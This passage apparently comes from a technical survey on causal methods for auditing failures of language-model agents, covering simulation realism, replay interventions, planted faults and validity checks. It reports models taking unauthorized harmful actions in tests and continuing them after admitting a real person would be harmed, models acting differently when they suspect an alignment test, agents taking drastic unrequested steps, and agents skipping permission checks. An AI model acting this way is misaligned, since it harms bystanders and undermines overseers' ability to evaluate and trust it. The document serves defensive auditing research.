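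Suspicion that a run is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, a model in one of the institute's security tests took unauthorized actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-examined the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* and ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Most models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated, and most described the services as real more often than as simulated. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, stating in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

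Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that may bias simulations in opposite directions. A simulation may overestimate misbehaviour if the model thinks the services are fake and concludes that nobody can get hurt, but underestimate it if the model thinks someone is testing its alignment and behaves better as a result. In their scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 took the most serious unauthorized step in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

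Combining the two beliefs in one column could hide both effects. Suppose an agent does harm in 10% of runs without suspicion, 18% of runs where it thinks the services are fake, and 2% of runs where it thinks it is in an alignment test. If the two beliefs are equally common and never occur together, the agent also does harm in 10% of runs with either belief. Suspicion and harm are then independent in the table, and PC deletes the edge between them. This cancellation violates faithfulness, and the auditor would have caused it by defining the column too broadly.

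Recording what the model writes about its situation doesn't fully solve the problem, because the statement may not be what causes the behaviour. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes from which Claude Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding evidence that its target was a real person. With 16 such edits, the model usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that continuing would harm someone real, but it continued in every run. The researchers also found that its reasons for calling the target simulated were often invalid and always favoured continuing. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the plan shapes the stated belief. If so, a causal arrow from "says the target is simulated" to "takes the harmful action" would point at least partly the wrong way. Anthropic found that every severely harmful run in its own simulation contained some statement that the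 situation was fake, which could be interpreted the same way.

The results in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) point towards better behaviour under suspicion. The benchmark has eleven laboratory and household tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction is dangerous because of something in the scene. It tests six models on each task in six settings, from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it rose from 2% to 80%. Both settings were artificial, since no physical robot was involved, but the gap suggests that asking a model what an agent would do is a poor substitute for running the agent.

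DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models showed a difference in the same direction. Alt warns that if this holds more generally, simulated tests of robots will underestimate unsafe behaviour in deployment, but notes that awareness didn't seem to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

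The setting may explain part of the gap. Suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes in the four settings where the model gave a single answer, but in only 6% in the two where it acted step by step. Unsafe actions were rarer in the single-answer settings (21% against 43%). Even if suspicion had no effect within either group, about 24% of suspicious episodes would be unsafe, compared with 29% of the rest. This calculation is rough because the suspicion rates come only from episodes with visible reasoning. The distortion could be larger for DeepSeek's model, whose behaviour varied much more between settings. Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious episodes within each setting would be more informative than pooling them.

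Making a simulation more realistic can change what it finds and how often. In *Petri* audits, one language model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the model under test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the inventing model draft several versions of each action and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. Another copy then picked the version that looked most like real use. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared these audits with real conversations, it ranked the audit as more realistic 26% of the time, up from 10%.

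The types of failure changed too. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's misbehaviour came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The more realistic audits rarely set up situations that led to such steps, and GPT-5.5's overall score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose because it more often went along with harmful requests buried in routine work. The realistic audits were also longer, subtler and more gradual, so these changes can't be attributed to lower awareness alone. But graphs learned from the two sets of audits would probably show different causes of misbehaviour, even though the models were the same.

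### Synthetic data and running software

Cloud software engineers have used causal graphs to diagnose failures for longer than developers of language-model agents have. Their systems consist of many small programs, called microservices, and constantly produce measurements such as processor load and response time. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested nine causal discovery methods and 21 methods for finding the service at fault.

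The paper scored the learned graphs only on synthetic data. With default settings, no method had an F1 score above 0.54 for directed edges, and with 50 variables the best score was 0.38. The paper tested the diagnosis methods on both synthetic data and three benchmark applications running on real servers. These applications had deliberately introduced faults, such as an overloaded processor, so the results compare synthetic data with running software but don't cover natural failures. The comparison is also of diagnostic accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about the graphs.

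The table shows some of the results. Each score averages the chances that a method ranks the faulty service first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five. The synthetic datasets have ten variables, and the scores for the two applications are averages over five kinds of fault. RCD and BARO were given the exact time the failure began.

| Method | RCD's generator | CIRCA's generator | Online Boutique (12 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) |
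|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| PC graph with PageRank | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| BARO (no graph) | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

RCD did very well on data from a generator that its own developers wrote, but no better than random choice on data from another generator. CausalRCA did worse than random choice on both synthetic datasets but well on Online Boutique. Anyone who chose between the two methods using synthetic data would have picked the worse one for both applications.

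Pham and colleagues think the generators are partly to blame. RCD's generator creates a fault by changing the probabilities of a variable's values, whereas faults in running systems often show up as a surge in some measurement. BARO, which compares each measurement before and after the failure, is good at detecting surges, and it was the best of these methods on both applications even though it doesn't build a graph. Each generator was built around a particular idea of what a failure looks like, and that idea largely determined which methods seemed to work.

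### Why the robot graphs transferred

Some causal models learned in simulation have also worked on real robots. *Why did I fail?* (2022) describes a model that explains robot failures in tasks such as stacking cubes. The researchers learned the model in simulation and compared its predictions with how often real robots succeeded at chosen distances from the target position. The predicted probabilities matched the real success rates reasonably well without retraining, although real stacking began to fail at smaller distances than predicted. This is closer to a causal comparison than comparing overall failure rates, because it tests how success changes when someone changes a suspected cause.

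Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, learned a causal graph from an hour of simulated data for each of two scenarios, a poster session and a buffet. In the graph, time and place determine how crowded a spot is, crowds and obstacles slow the robot down, and speed affects how fast the battery drains. The researchers then kept every arrow and re-estimated the probabilities from two minutes of real data per scenario, recorded with 20 volunteers.

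Using the recalibrated model, a real robot reached all 19 waypoints on its planned routes through the two scenarios. With a standard shortest-path planner, it got stuck in crowds and reached only 5 of 15. This is good evidence that the system was useful, but the team assumed that the graph would hold in reality and did not relearn it there. An auditor of agents would most want to compare graphs learned separately in simulation and in reality. Castri and colleagues cite earlier work that made this comparison in a more limited scenario and found consistent structures.

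The navigation test was also a weak test of most of the arrows. The robot avoided crowds because the model predicted where they would form, but a simple table of average crowding at each place might have led to similar detours. Battery use was negligible over such short runs, so the test provided almost no evidence about the arrows into battery drain. The team leaves a larger set of trials to future work.

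Still, there are good reasons why the graph could carry over. The same researchers had built the simulator and programmed battery drain to depend on speed and obstacles. The discovery algorithm returned the graph they expected, so it may largely have recovered their knowledge of how robots and crowds behave. The algorithm also assumed that the robot's state could not affect time, place or obstacles, which settled the direction of many causal links in advance. The graph transferred because these assumptions were approximately true of the real building, and because a battery drains the same way whether or not the robot is being tested.

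Few of these advantages apply to language-model agents. Nobody can write down in advance why an agent skips a permission check, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out. Running the real agent in a simulator avoids the need to model it, but the agent can then react to the simulator itself. Castri and colleagues expect the graph to need relearning if it omits important factors or if people start behaving in qualitatively different ways, such as deliberately blocking the robot.

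Recalibration could still help an auditor who has a few real runs. If the simulator produced a false arrow from context length to skipped checks, the re-estimated rates of skipped checks would be about the same for long and short contexts, so the arrow would have little effect. But re-estimating the rates can't add an arrow that the simulator missed. If simulated customers were always patient, the graph can't represent the effect of impatience, even if that effect is clear in the real runs.

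Failures are also much rarer than the events the robot had to measure. Its sensor recorded people's positions ten times a second, or 1,200 readings in two minutes. In 100 real runs of the toy agent, the auditor would expect about 12 skipped checks, only two or three of which led to harm. Those counts are enough to estimate roughly how often the agent skips the check, but far too small to recalibrate the arrow from skipped checks to harm.

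## Interventions: ablation, replay and planted faults

Even with only two or three harmful runs, an auditor who can restart them can change something and see how they end. Besides adding data, this can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, which observation alone often can't do.

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) made this point in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, using agents that had learned by trial and error to move around simple grids. In one experiment, a reward lay at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze, and the type of floor always matched its position. Two agents each found the reward about 99% of the time, and their behavior in these runs looked the same. The researchers then randomized the reward's position without changing the floor. One agent still found the reward 99.6% of the time. The other went to the correct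 end only about half the time, because it had been following the floor.

Another experiment required an agent to remember a cue from the start of a corridor. An agent with no memory still reached the correct end in about 98% of runs. It walked along the wall on the side where the reward would be, so its position recorded the cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in at most 11% of runs. The same push made no difference to an agent with a memory.

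Interventions can also show which way a causal arrow points. In a third experiment, a red and a blue agent each stepped left or right. One chose at random and the other copied it about nine times in ten. They moved at the same moment, so timestamps can't show which one leads, and more observations wouldn't help because the combined frequencies are the same in either case. Forcing the red agent to step left helps distinguish the two cases. If blue leads, it still steps right half the time, but if it copies red, it steps right only 10% of the time. A blue step to the right therefore makes it 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% likely that blue leads, close to the 82% the researchers obtained.

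The researchers could exactly rewind the programs these agents ran in. They also had to choose what to vary, and Déletang and colleagues note that identifying a confounder can be much harder than discovering that one exists.

### The effect of one step

For a language-model agent, the natural unit to change is a step. Take a failed run with history h before step t, where the agent did a. Replace a with a′, let the agent continue, and repeat. The effect of the step is the difference in the probability of failure, F:

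$$\Delta_t = P(F = 1 \mid h,\, do(A_t = a)) - P(F = 1 \mid h,\, do(A_t = a')).$$

Suppose 30 of 100 replays succeed with the original step and 55 of 100 succeed with the replacement. The failure rate falls from 70% to 45%, an effect of 25 percentage points. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} = 0.068,$$

so the 95% interval is 25 ± 13 points, or about 12 to 38. With 20 replays of each kind and the same success rates, it would be about −5 to 55, and the auditor could not rule out that the change did nothing.

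The replays with the original step serve the same purpose as the generic retries in the CEG-Agent experiments. Without these replays, the auditor would credit the replacement with all 55 successes, when about 30 would have happened anyway. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes the comparison in its score, which is the difference between two success rates after the run resumes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard that also calls for controls with an unedited history.

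Testing every step of a 40-step run this way takes 8,000 replays, because each step needs its own control. Most published methods therefore use far fewer replays.

### One successful replay

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a language model propose three corrections for each step of a failed run. The step's responsibility score is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbb{1}[\text{the run succeeds with correction } k],$$

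which is 1 if any correction rescues the run and 0 otherwise. This shows that a rescue is possible but not how likely it is. If 30% of replays would succeed whatever happened at the step, a useless set of corrections would still earn a score of 1 about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Luck probably doesn't play so large a part in their experiments, because in most of the repaired runs only one or two steps scored 1. There is no control that would show how large a part it does play.

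When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one with the highest "minimality", a score based on how many tokens (pieces of words) stay in the same position. Preferring small repairs is sensible because they are easier to interpret than a rewritten run. But the measure is a little odd, because adding a word at the end of a step barely lowers the score, while adding it at the beginning shifts every later token and can bring the score close to zero. Adding "not" can also reverse a step's meaning without changing much text.

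CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). Of these repairs, 181 were on two web-search benchmarks where no program could re-run the rest of the task, so a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. These counterfactual runs never took place, as with the simulated "optimal" steps in CDC-MAS. A manual check of 30 repairs per benchmark confirmed 91% on one and 86% on the other.

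The prompt for repairs also contained the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures, and by 6 points on MedBrowseComp. It made little difference on arithmetic and slightly improved results on programming. A repair that depends on the answer may show only that the agent lacked information, not that it went wrong at the repaired step.

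CausalFlow needs the agent to write its work as typed steps with explicit dependencies. In this format the model failed 330 of 1,319 arithmetic problems, compared with 157 when it reasoned freely, so the logging format may have caused about half the failures that CausalFlow then explained. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that the repairs brought accuracy back to the level of free reasoning. That helps a developer who wants correct answers, but an auditor would be diagnosing failures caused partly by the logging format.

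On programming tasks, Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80% of its failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, but made larger edits. A failure that no small edit repairs may still have a cause that doesn't lie in a single step, such as a poor overall plan.

### The earliest rescue

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to label training data. It defines the "decisive error" as the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed, much as Who&When does. For each failed run, an analyser model receives the log, the error messages and the correct solution. It corrects the first step and re-runs the rest, then does the same with the second step, and so on until a run succeeds.

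Random variation pushes these labels towards the start of the run. Suppose the true decisive error is at step 21 and correcting each earlier step has a 5% chance of rescuing the run by luck. The search would then stop too early 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A graph built from such labels would exaggerate the importance of early steps even if none of the failures were planted.

To get more examples, AgenTracer also corrupts steps in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. The location of the planted fault is certain, but the fault may not have caused the failure. If the re-run fails for another reason, a harmless change is still labeled as the cause. Replaying the original run several times without the change would show how often it fails anyway.

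The labels contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues used more than 2,000 labelled runs to train Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the model had no access to the correct answer, training raised its step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on the algorithm-assembled teams, and from 3.5% to 20.7% on Magentic-One. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. People made the Who&When labels by reading logs, so these results are evidence that the replay labels agree with human judgement to some extent. They don't show that either set of labels is causally correct.

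### What to put in place of a step

Both methods replace a step with a better one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) objects that this differs from having the same agent take the step again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead draws a new step from the agent's own behaviour and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

The two approaches can give very different effects. Suppose the agent skipped its permission check in a toy-audit run with a long context and a tool error. Harm follows a skipped check 20% of the time and a completed one 1% of the time, so putting in the check lowers the probability of harm by 19 percentage points. Having the agent take the step again lowers it by only 9.5 points, because the agent skips the check in half of such situations and the probability of harm is still 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%. If the agent always skipped the check in this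 situation, repeating the step would show no effect, however much harm the skipping did.

Resampling the step is the right way to test whether one unlucky choice changed the outcome, but it doesn't work well for finding the agent's bad habits, which a safety auditor usually wants to fix. The auditor has to supply an alternative step to find those.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

An explanation of one failure might apply only to that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by constructing "sibling" tasks, which keep the condition that supposedly triggered the error and change other details. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but stopped before saving its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result in another format. The same agent then attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the error recurs.

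The researchers tested 119 of their 239 explanations. Of the 94 with at least three siblings, 48 never recurred, 26 recurred in some siblings, and 20 recurred in at least two thirds. So about half of the adequately tested explanations predicted no new failures. Each explanation came from a language model's reading of a real failed run, which is also how several methods draw their causal arrows.

The test is lenient because each task allowed three attempts and one recurrence was enough to count. An error that occurs in 30% of attempts would appear at least once in 66% of siblings, and in two or more of three siblings about 73% of the time. The test is also incomplete because every sibling contains the suspected trigger. An agent that often forgets to save files, whatever the task, would pass as easily as one that forgets only after a long computation. Adding matching tasks without the trigger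 would distinguish these cases, and would turn the test from one of prediction into an intervention on the suspected cause.

The siblings are also generated, which carries the usual risks. Over 1,451 rounds of building test tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common fault, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Without that review, many of the recorded failures and successes would have reflected flaws in the tests rather than the agents' behavior.

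### Confirming an arrow inside a simulator

The methods so far look for a step or an error, while *CAMO* studies whole populations of simulated agents. It uses interventions to determine the direction of causal links when independence tests can't. It runs the simulator in pairs. Both runs in a pair start from the same state and use the same random seeds for the environment and the order of events. The only planned difference is the value of one variable, X.

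Sharing seeds makes small effects easier to detect. In the earlier example, suppose the replays come in 100 pairs, and every pair that succeeds with the original step also succeeds with the replacement. The replacement then turns 25 failures into successes. The effect is still 25 points, but the interval narrows from about 12–38 points to about 17–33, because the two runs in each pair share much of their randomness, which cancels when they are compared.

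CAMO's proposition about direction uses the largest change in the distribution of Z that setting X can produce:

$$\delta(X \to Z) = \sup_{x,x'} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(Z \mid do(X = x)),\; P(Z \mid do(X = x'))\big).$$

For a yes/no variable, the distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the difference between two rates. If δ is above zero, any graph in which X is not a direct or indirect cause of Z is wrong, and enough paired runs will rule it out. In the toy audit, the rate of harm is 20% when the agent is forced to skip its check and 1% when it is forced to make it, so δ(S → H) is 0.19. The agent skips its check in 12% of runs whether harm is planted or prevented, so δ(H → S) is 0.

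The proof assumes that the intervention is "approximately surgical", meaning that it changes X and almost nothing else. That is hard to guarantee with language models. An auditor could make an agent skip its check by deleting the instruction from the prompt, but this also shortens the context and might make the agent less cautious in general. Any extra harm could come from one of those side effects rather than from the skipped check.

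In CAMO's simulated delivery platform, where the true graph was known, removing the counterfactual tests raised the number of wrong edges from 5 to 10. The tests did not change how accurately the variables next to the outcome were identified, so they mainly improved the rest of the graph.

The paper calls the resulting directions "simulator-specific causal evidence" and warns that they may not hold elsewhere. An intervention can eliminate a confounder, but not an artifact of a generator that is still running during the experiment. For example, if a fault injector breaks tools only in long runs, paired runs would confirm the arrow L → E that the injector creates.

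Shared seeds are also easier to arrange for a simulator than for the model inside it. According to the proposed reporting standard, exact replay may be unavailable for company-hosted models, as it was on the one service its researchers tried. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) criticizes earlier work for rebuilding a model's state from text without measuring how much noise this adds. When exact replay is unavailable, the auditor has to run both versions many times and compare the rates.

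### Planted faults as an answer key

Researchers can also use planted faults to check a diagnosis. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) planted fifteen kinds of fault in 297 solved software tasks, after checking that each unmodified run still solved its task. Of the 3,868 planted faults, 35.7% made a successful run fail. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure 44% to 50% of the time, compared with only 6.7% for faults in the context.

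A separate language model, the supervisor, then read 1,354 of the failed runs. It named the exact faulty step in 36.9% of them.

| Planted fault | Runs | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tool arguments | 135 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Subtly wrong fix | 252 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Malformed tool call | 162 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Deleted key edit | 90 | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Stopping too early | 169 | 0% | 100% |
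| Duplicated retry | 244 | 0% | 3.7% |
| All faults | 1,354 | 36.9% | 57.3% |

Some of these errors are technicalities. When a fault removes a message, the supervisor tends to name the next one, because the removed message is no longer there to name. Counting those answers as correct for the two removal faults would raise the overall figure to about 55%. The errors on duplicated retries are real failures, since the supervisor's answers were almost never close.

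The supervisor did better at naming the kind of fault. Its candidates included the right category in 98.7% of runs, although it listed nearly three on average. Its first choice was right in 62.0% of runs. Planted faults can leave traces in the text, so natural ones may be harder to locate. On 208 natural failures with human labels, the supervisor's first choice was a labelled step in 22.6% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a random guess.

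Wang and colleagues also prove that rereading a log can't overcome ambiguity in it. Suppose a tool call failed either because of a timeout or because of bad arguments, with prior probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Let β₀ measure how much the evidence from the two causes overlaps, from 0 (the log reveals the cause) to 1 (the logs look alike). Without new evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

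$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\beta_0^2.$$

With equal priors and an overlap of 0.8, even the most capable reader has an error rate of at least 16%. Running checks adds evidence, and two checks with an overlap of 0.5 each bring the error of the best decision rule down to at most ½ × 0.8 × 0.5² = 10%. A check whose result would be the same under both causes doesn't help, because its overlap is 1.

VERSE's diagnostic tool replays the recorded commands after a changed step without calling a model. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but the agent can't react to the change. Such a replay could show that a tool error corrupts a file, but not that it makes the agent skip its next check, because the agent's next action is already in the recording. To measure the effect of the error on the skipped check (E → S), the auditor has to let the agent continue on its own after the fault.

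### When the fault never arrives

Sometimes the planned intervention doesn't happen. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) placed a fault injector between agents and their tools, using a mix of faults based on problem reports from public software projects. Each task ran both with and without faults. Of the 450 runs assigned a fault, 55 (12.2%) received none. In 29 of these, the agent never called a tool. In the other 26, the injector selected an intermittent fault that didn't fire before the run ended.

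Those 55 runs are not a random sample. The agent's own behaviour partly determined which runs they were, and their tasks also had lower scores without faults (7.6 out of 10, against 8.2 for the rest). Iannillo and colleagues therefore compare the groups as assigned, rather than dropping the 55 runs or counting them as fault-free. This is standard practice in medical trials when some patients don't take the treatment. On that basis, the average score fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Without the 55 runs, it would have fallen by 67%.

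Counting faults is even more misleading. Among completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher, though the interval just includes zero. This isn't because faults improve an agent's work. Most faults were permanent and began with the first tool call, so an agent that kept calling tools met more faults while also collecting more partial results. A causal graph learned from data with a column for the number of faults received could easily show faults as harmless. A column for the assigned condition would avoid this, because the agent can't affect it.

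### What a rescue leaves open

A change can prevent a failure without fixing its cause. An agent might misread an instruction at step 3 and delete the wrong branch at step 30. Making it ask the user for permission at step 29 would rescue the run, but the misreading would remain and might do damage elsewhere. In VERSE, correcting one step rescued 50.3% of 298 failed runs. VERSE required each rescue to work twice, which guards against luck, but some of the corrections may still have prevented the failure without fixing its cause.

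*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) likewise found that the value of an intervention depends on the type of failure but doesn't directly identify that type. It recommends labeling the failure before looking at the result of the intervention, so that a successful repair can't influence the label. The labels can still be unreliable. On a set of mathematics problems, two language models gave the same label 73% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.08, where 1 is perfect.

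Ablation, which removes a component or input, can miss a cause that has a backup. For example, an agent might be able to find a forbidden credential in either of two files. It does harm in 20% of runs if it finds one and 1% if it doesn't. Deleting either file alone changes nothing, because the agent uses the other. An auditor might conclude that neither file matters, even though deleting both would prevent nearly all the harm.

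*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes using Shapley values for such cases. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding one component over every order in which the components could be added. Each file gets (19 + 0)/2 = 9.5 points. Each would also get 9.5 points if the agent needed both files to do harm, for instance because each held half of a password. Single ablations distinguish the two cases, since removing one file has no effect in the first and an effect of 19 points in the second. An auditor should therefore report the single and joint removals as well as the average. With 40 steps there are about a trillion combinations, so in practice the auditor can test only a few.

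Planting two faults at once is the reverse of joint removal. In VERSE, two faults together turned 81.0% of successful runs into failures, more than either fault alone, so single-fault tests understate the effect of several faults. The result doesn't show that the faults amplify each other, because two independent faults that each made 56% of runs fail would also make 81% fail together.

The altered step may also be one the agent would never produce. Déletang and colleagues noted that in their grid worlds an analyst can force events the system would never generate, such as a lava tile appearing beside the agent. With language models, the problem is less obvious. If a stronger model writes the corrected step, the agent reads that text before every later action, and the text's careful tone might improve the rest of the run. The replay would then measure the effect of the tone as well as the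 correction. Sampling alternatives from the agent itself avoids this, but rare alternatives require many samples. If the agent makes its check only 2% of the time in some situation, an auditor needs about 5,000 samples of that step to get 100 examples.

More replays can't correct a faulty copy of the environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports that averaging two replays recovered some of the accuracy lost to random noise, but states that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. If a restored environment always lacks the agent's login, every replay may fail, and a step that mattered in the real run will then appear to have no effect. Replays that keep the original step would reveal the fault only if the auditor knew how often the live system succeeded from that point.

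The failures that matter most in a safety audit often can't be replayed on the live system. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), irreversible actions, outside services and cost may limit interventions. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's data, measuring the effect of one earlier step would take many replays. Those have to run in a simulator, because replays on the live system could delete real data.

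## Validity checks for a safety audit

Experiments on real runs are slow and sometimes dangerous, so an auditor should save them for arrows in the causal graph that have passed faster, safer checks. Seven such checks, run in order, can expose many generator artifacts. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure on agent data, but nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on a causal graph of agent failures.

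### 1. Record what made each run

The auditor adds columns to every run for its source (real or generated), the agent and simulator versions, any planted fault, whether a filter rejects it, and whether a repair script changes it. Rejected runs stay in the table, and the original values of edited fields stay in separate columns. The auditor then learns the graph from all the runs, with the extra columns included.

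The theory comes from *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016), which calls such columns context variables and shows that standard discovery algorithms can handle them like any others. It helps to tell the algorithm which context variables are unaffected by anything in the run, such as the run's source or a fault assigned beforehand by coin flip. The filter and repair columns depend on what happened in the run, so the auditor should allow arrows from the run into those columns but forbid them into the source column.

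If an edge between context length (L) and tool errors (E) disappears once the source column is in the table, mixing simulated and real runs probably created it. An arrow from the source to a behaviour, such as skipping a permission check (S), is more serious. It means that the agent behaves differently in the simulator, or that the table lacks some other cause of skipping. An arrow from the source to L but not to S does little harm. For example, simulated runs may have long contexts more often than real ones, while the agent skips the check at the same rate in both for each combination of L and E.

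With few real runs, the absence of that arrow is weak evidence. If the agent skips the check in 12% of 52 real runs and 6% of 1,000 simulated ones, the expected test statistic is about 3, below the threshold of 3.84. The source column can also stand for several differences at once. Mooij and colleagues warn that batches of laboratory cells may differ in who handled them as well as in which chemical they received. If every simulated run used an older version of the agent, no algorithm could separate the effect of the version from that of the simulator.

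Mooij and colleagues tested their approach on simulated and protein data. Zhao and colleagues worked with agent data and tagged each record with its source and the process that produced its label, which let them find the shortcut in the order of listed permissions. They didn't learn a causal graph.

### 2. Switch off the suspected mechanism

To test an arrow, the auditor builds a version of the agent in which that arrow can't exist and runs it through the same simulator, filter and repair script. If the arrow still appears in the learned graph, it is an artifact. For L → S, a short program could replace the agent's decision about the permission check and skip the check in 12% of runs, regardless of context length.

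This check needs more than one dataset, because independence tests also make mistakes by chance. In the toy agent, tools fail (E) equally often in long and short runs (L), so there is already no L → E effect to remove. The balanced table keeps every harmful run and one in thirty of the others, and this filtering makes L and E dependent. In repeated samples of 1,500 balanced runs, a test at the 5% level would find a dependence about half the time, compared with 5% if the filter had created none.

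The auditor should remove only the suspected causal effect when building a stand-in for the agent. In the earlier example, a script that marked the check as skipped in every harmful run created a false edge from context length to harm (H). The script can create this edge only if context length really affects skipping. Replacing all the agent's behaviour with independent coin flips would therefore make the edge disappear, and the auditor would wrongly attribute it to the agent. If the stand-in keeps the agent's original skip rates and lacks only a direct effect of length on harm, the false edge returns.

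A clean result is also informative only if the test could have found an artifact. Zhao and colleagues tested their checks by planting known artifacts, but had confirmed detection for only three of six checks. An earlier version of their software gave every method a score of zero, and they found the bug only because one control had a known correct answer. An auditor could make the fault injector break tools only in long runs, then confirm that L → E appears.

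A programmed stand-in can't react to signs that it is being tested. If the real agent skips fewer checks in long simulated runs because it reacts to such signs, the arrow will disappear when the stand-in replaces the agent. The arrow will then pass this check, although it may not hold in deployment. When a language model writes whole trajectories, there is no agent to replace, so the auditor can instead choose L, E and S by separate coin flips, prompt the model to write runs with those values, and test whether the three are linked in the runs that pass the filters. This check is inferred from the theory of how generators change data, and no published study appears to have run it on agent logs.

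### 3. Compare with trivial baselines

If sort-and-regress returns the same arrows as the chosen algorithm, the arrows' directions may reflect only the variables' variances. For graphs of single runs, the equivalent baseline is always blaming the step in the same position. In Xu and Gao's tests on two video-analysis agents, blaming the final step was right in 63.3% of runs on average, while GPT-4.1 was right in 59.8%.

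Adjusting for step count needs more care. Zhao and colleagues measured how well different features separate failed runs from successful ones, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In one collection of software tasks, failed runs tended to be shorter. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another raised the score by 0.147 over a baseline that was linear in run length. When the baseline allowed a curved relation with length, the score changed by −0.005, with an interval that included zero. On τ-bench, the gain was about 0.045 with either baseline. They chose the curved baseline after seeing the linear results, so they call this analysis exploratory. It still suggests that an independence test that adjusts for step count with a straight line can leave a false edge in a graph.

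Random graphs provide another baseline when the true graph is known, as it is for a programmed stand-in. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each learned graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows. It scores both by structural Hamming distance, the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows, and reports how often the random graph does at least as well. This matters for small graphs because a random graph can have few errors by chance. In the toy audit, 23 of the 152 loop-free graphs with four variables and three arrows are within two errors of the true one, so a random graph would match or beat a learned graph with two errors 15% of the time.

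An arrow that agrees with a baseline can still be correct, since early mistakes may really do more damage. Beating the baselines rules out only the shortcuts they use. Researchers have tested such baselines on agent data for locating and predicting failures, but apparently not for checking a graph's arrows.

### 4. Try to tell generated runs from real ones

The auditor trains a classifier to separate generated runs from real ones, using only the variables in the graph, and tests it on new runs. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier has found no useful difference. Tugnoli and colleagues report a related measure for synthetic tables, based on each record's nearest neighbours.

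If a classifier can tell simulated runs from real ones with high accuracy, that is a reason not to pool them without a column recording each run's source, but it doesn't show which arrows in the causal graph are wrong. The classifier may be relying only on a higher share of long contexts in one group. The auditor should therefore repeat the test among runs with the same context length and tool errors. If the classifier can still separate simulated from real runs by whether the agent skipped its check, the simulator has changed the agent's behaviour or omitted one of its causes.

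If a classifier has low accuracy at telling real runs from simulated ones, that is only weak evidence that the simulator has the right causal structure. Suppose a simulator matches the toy agent's overall rates of long contexts and skipped checks, but in the simulator context length has no effect on skipping. Using those two columns, even the best possible classifier would be right only 53% of the time, although the simulator is missing the arrow from context length to skipping. Detecting that small an improvement over guessing would take about 1,100 test runs, half of them real. Even identical tables can come from different causal graphs, as Markov equivalence shows.

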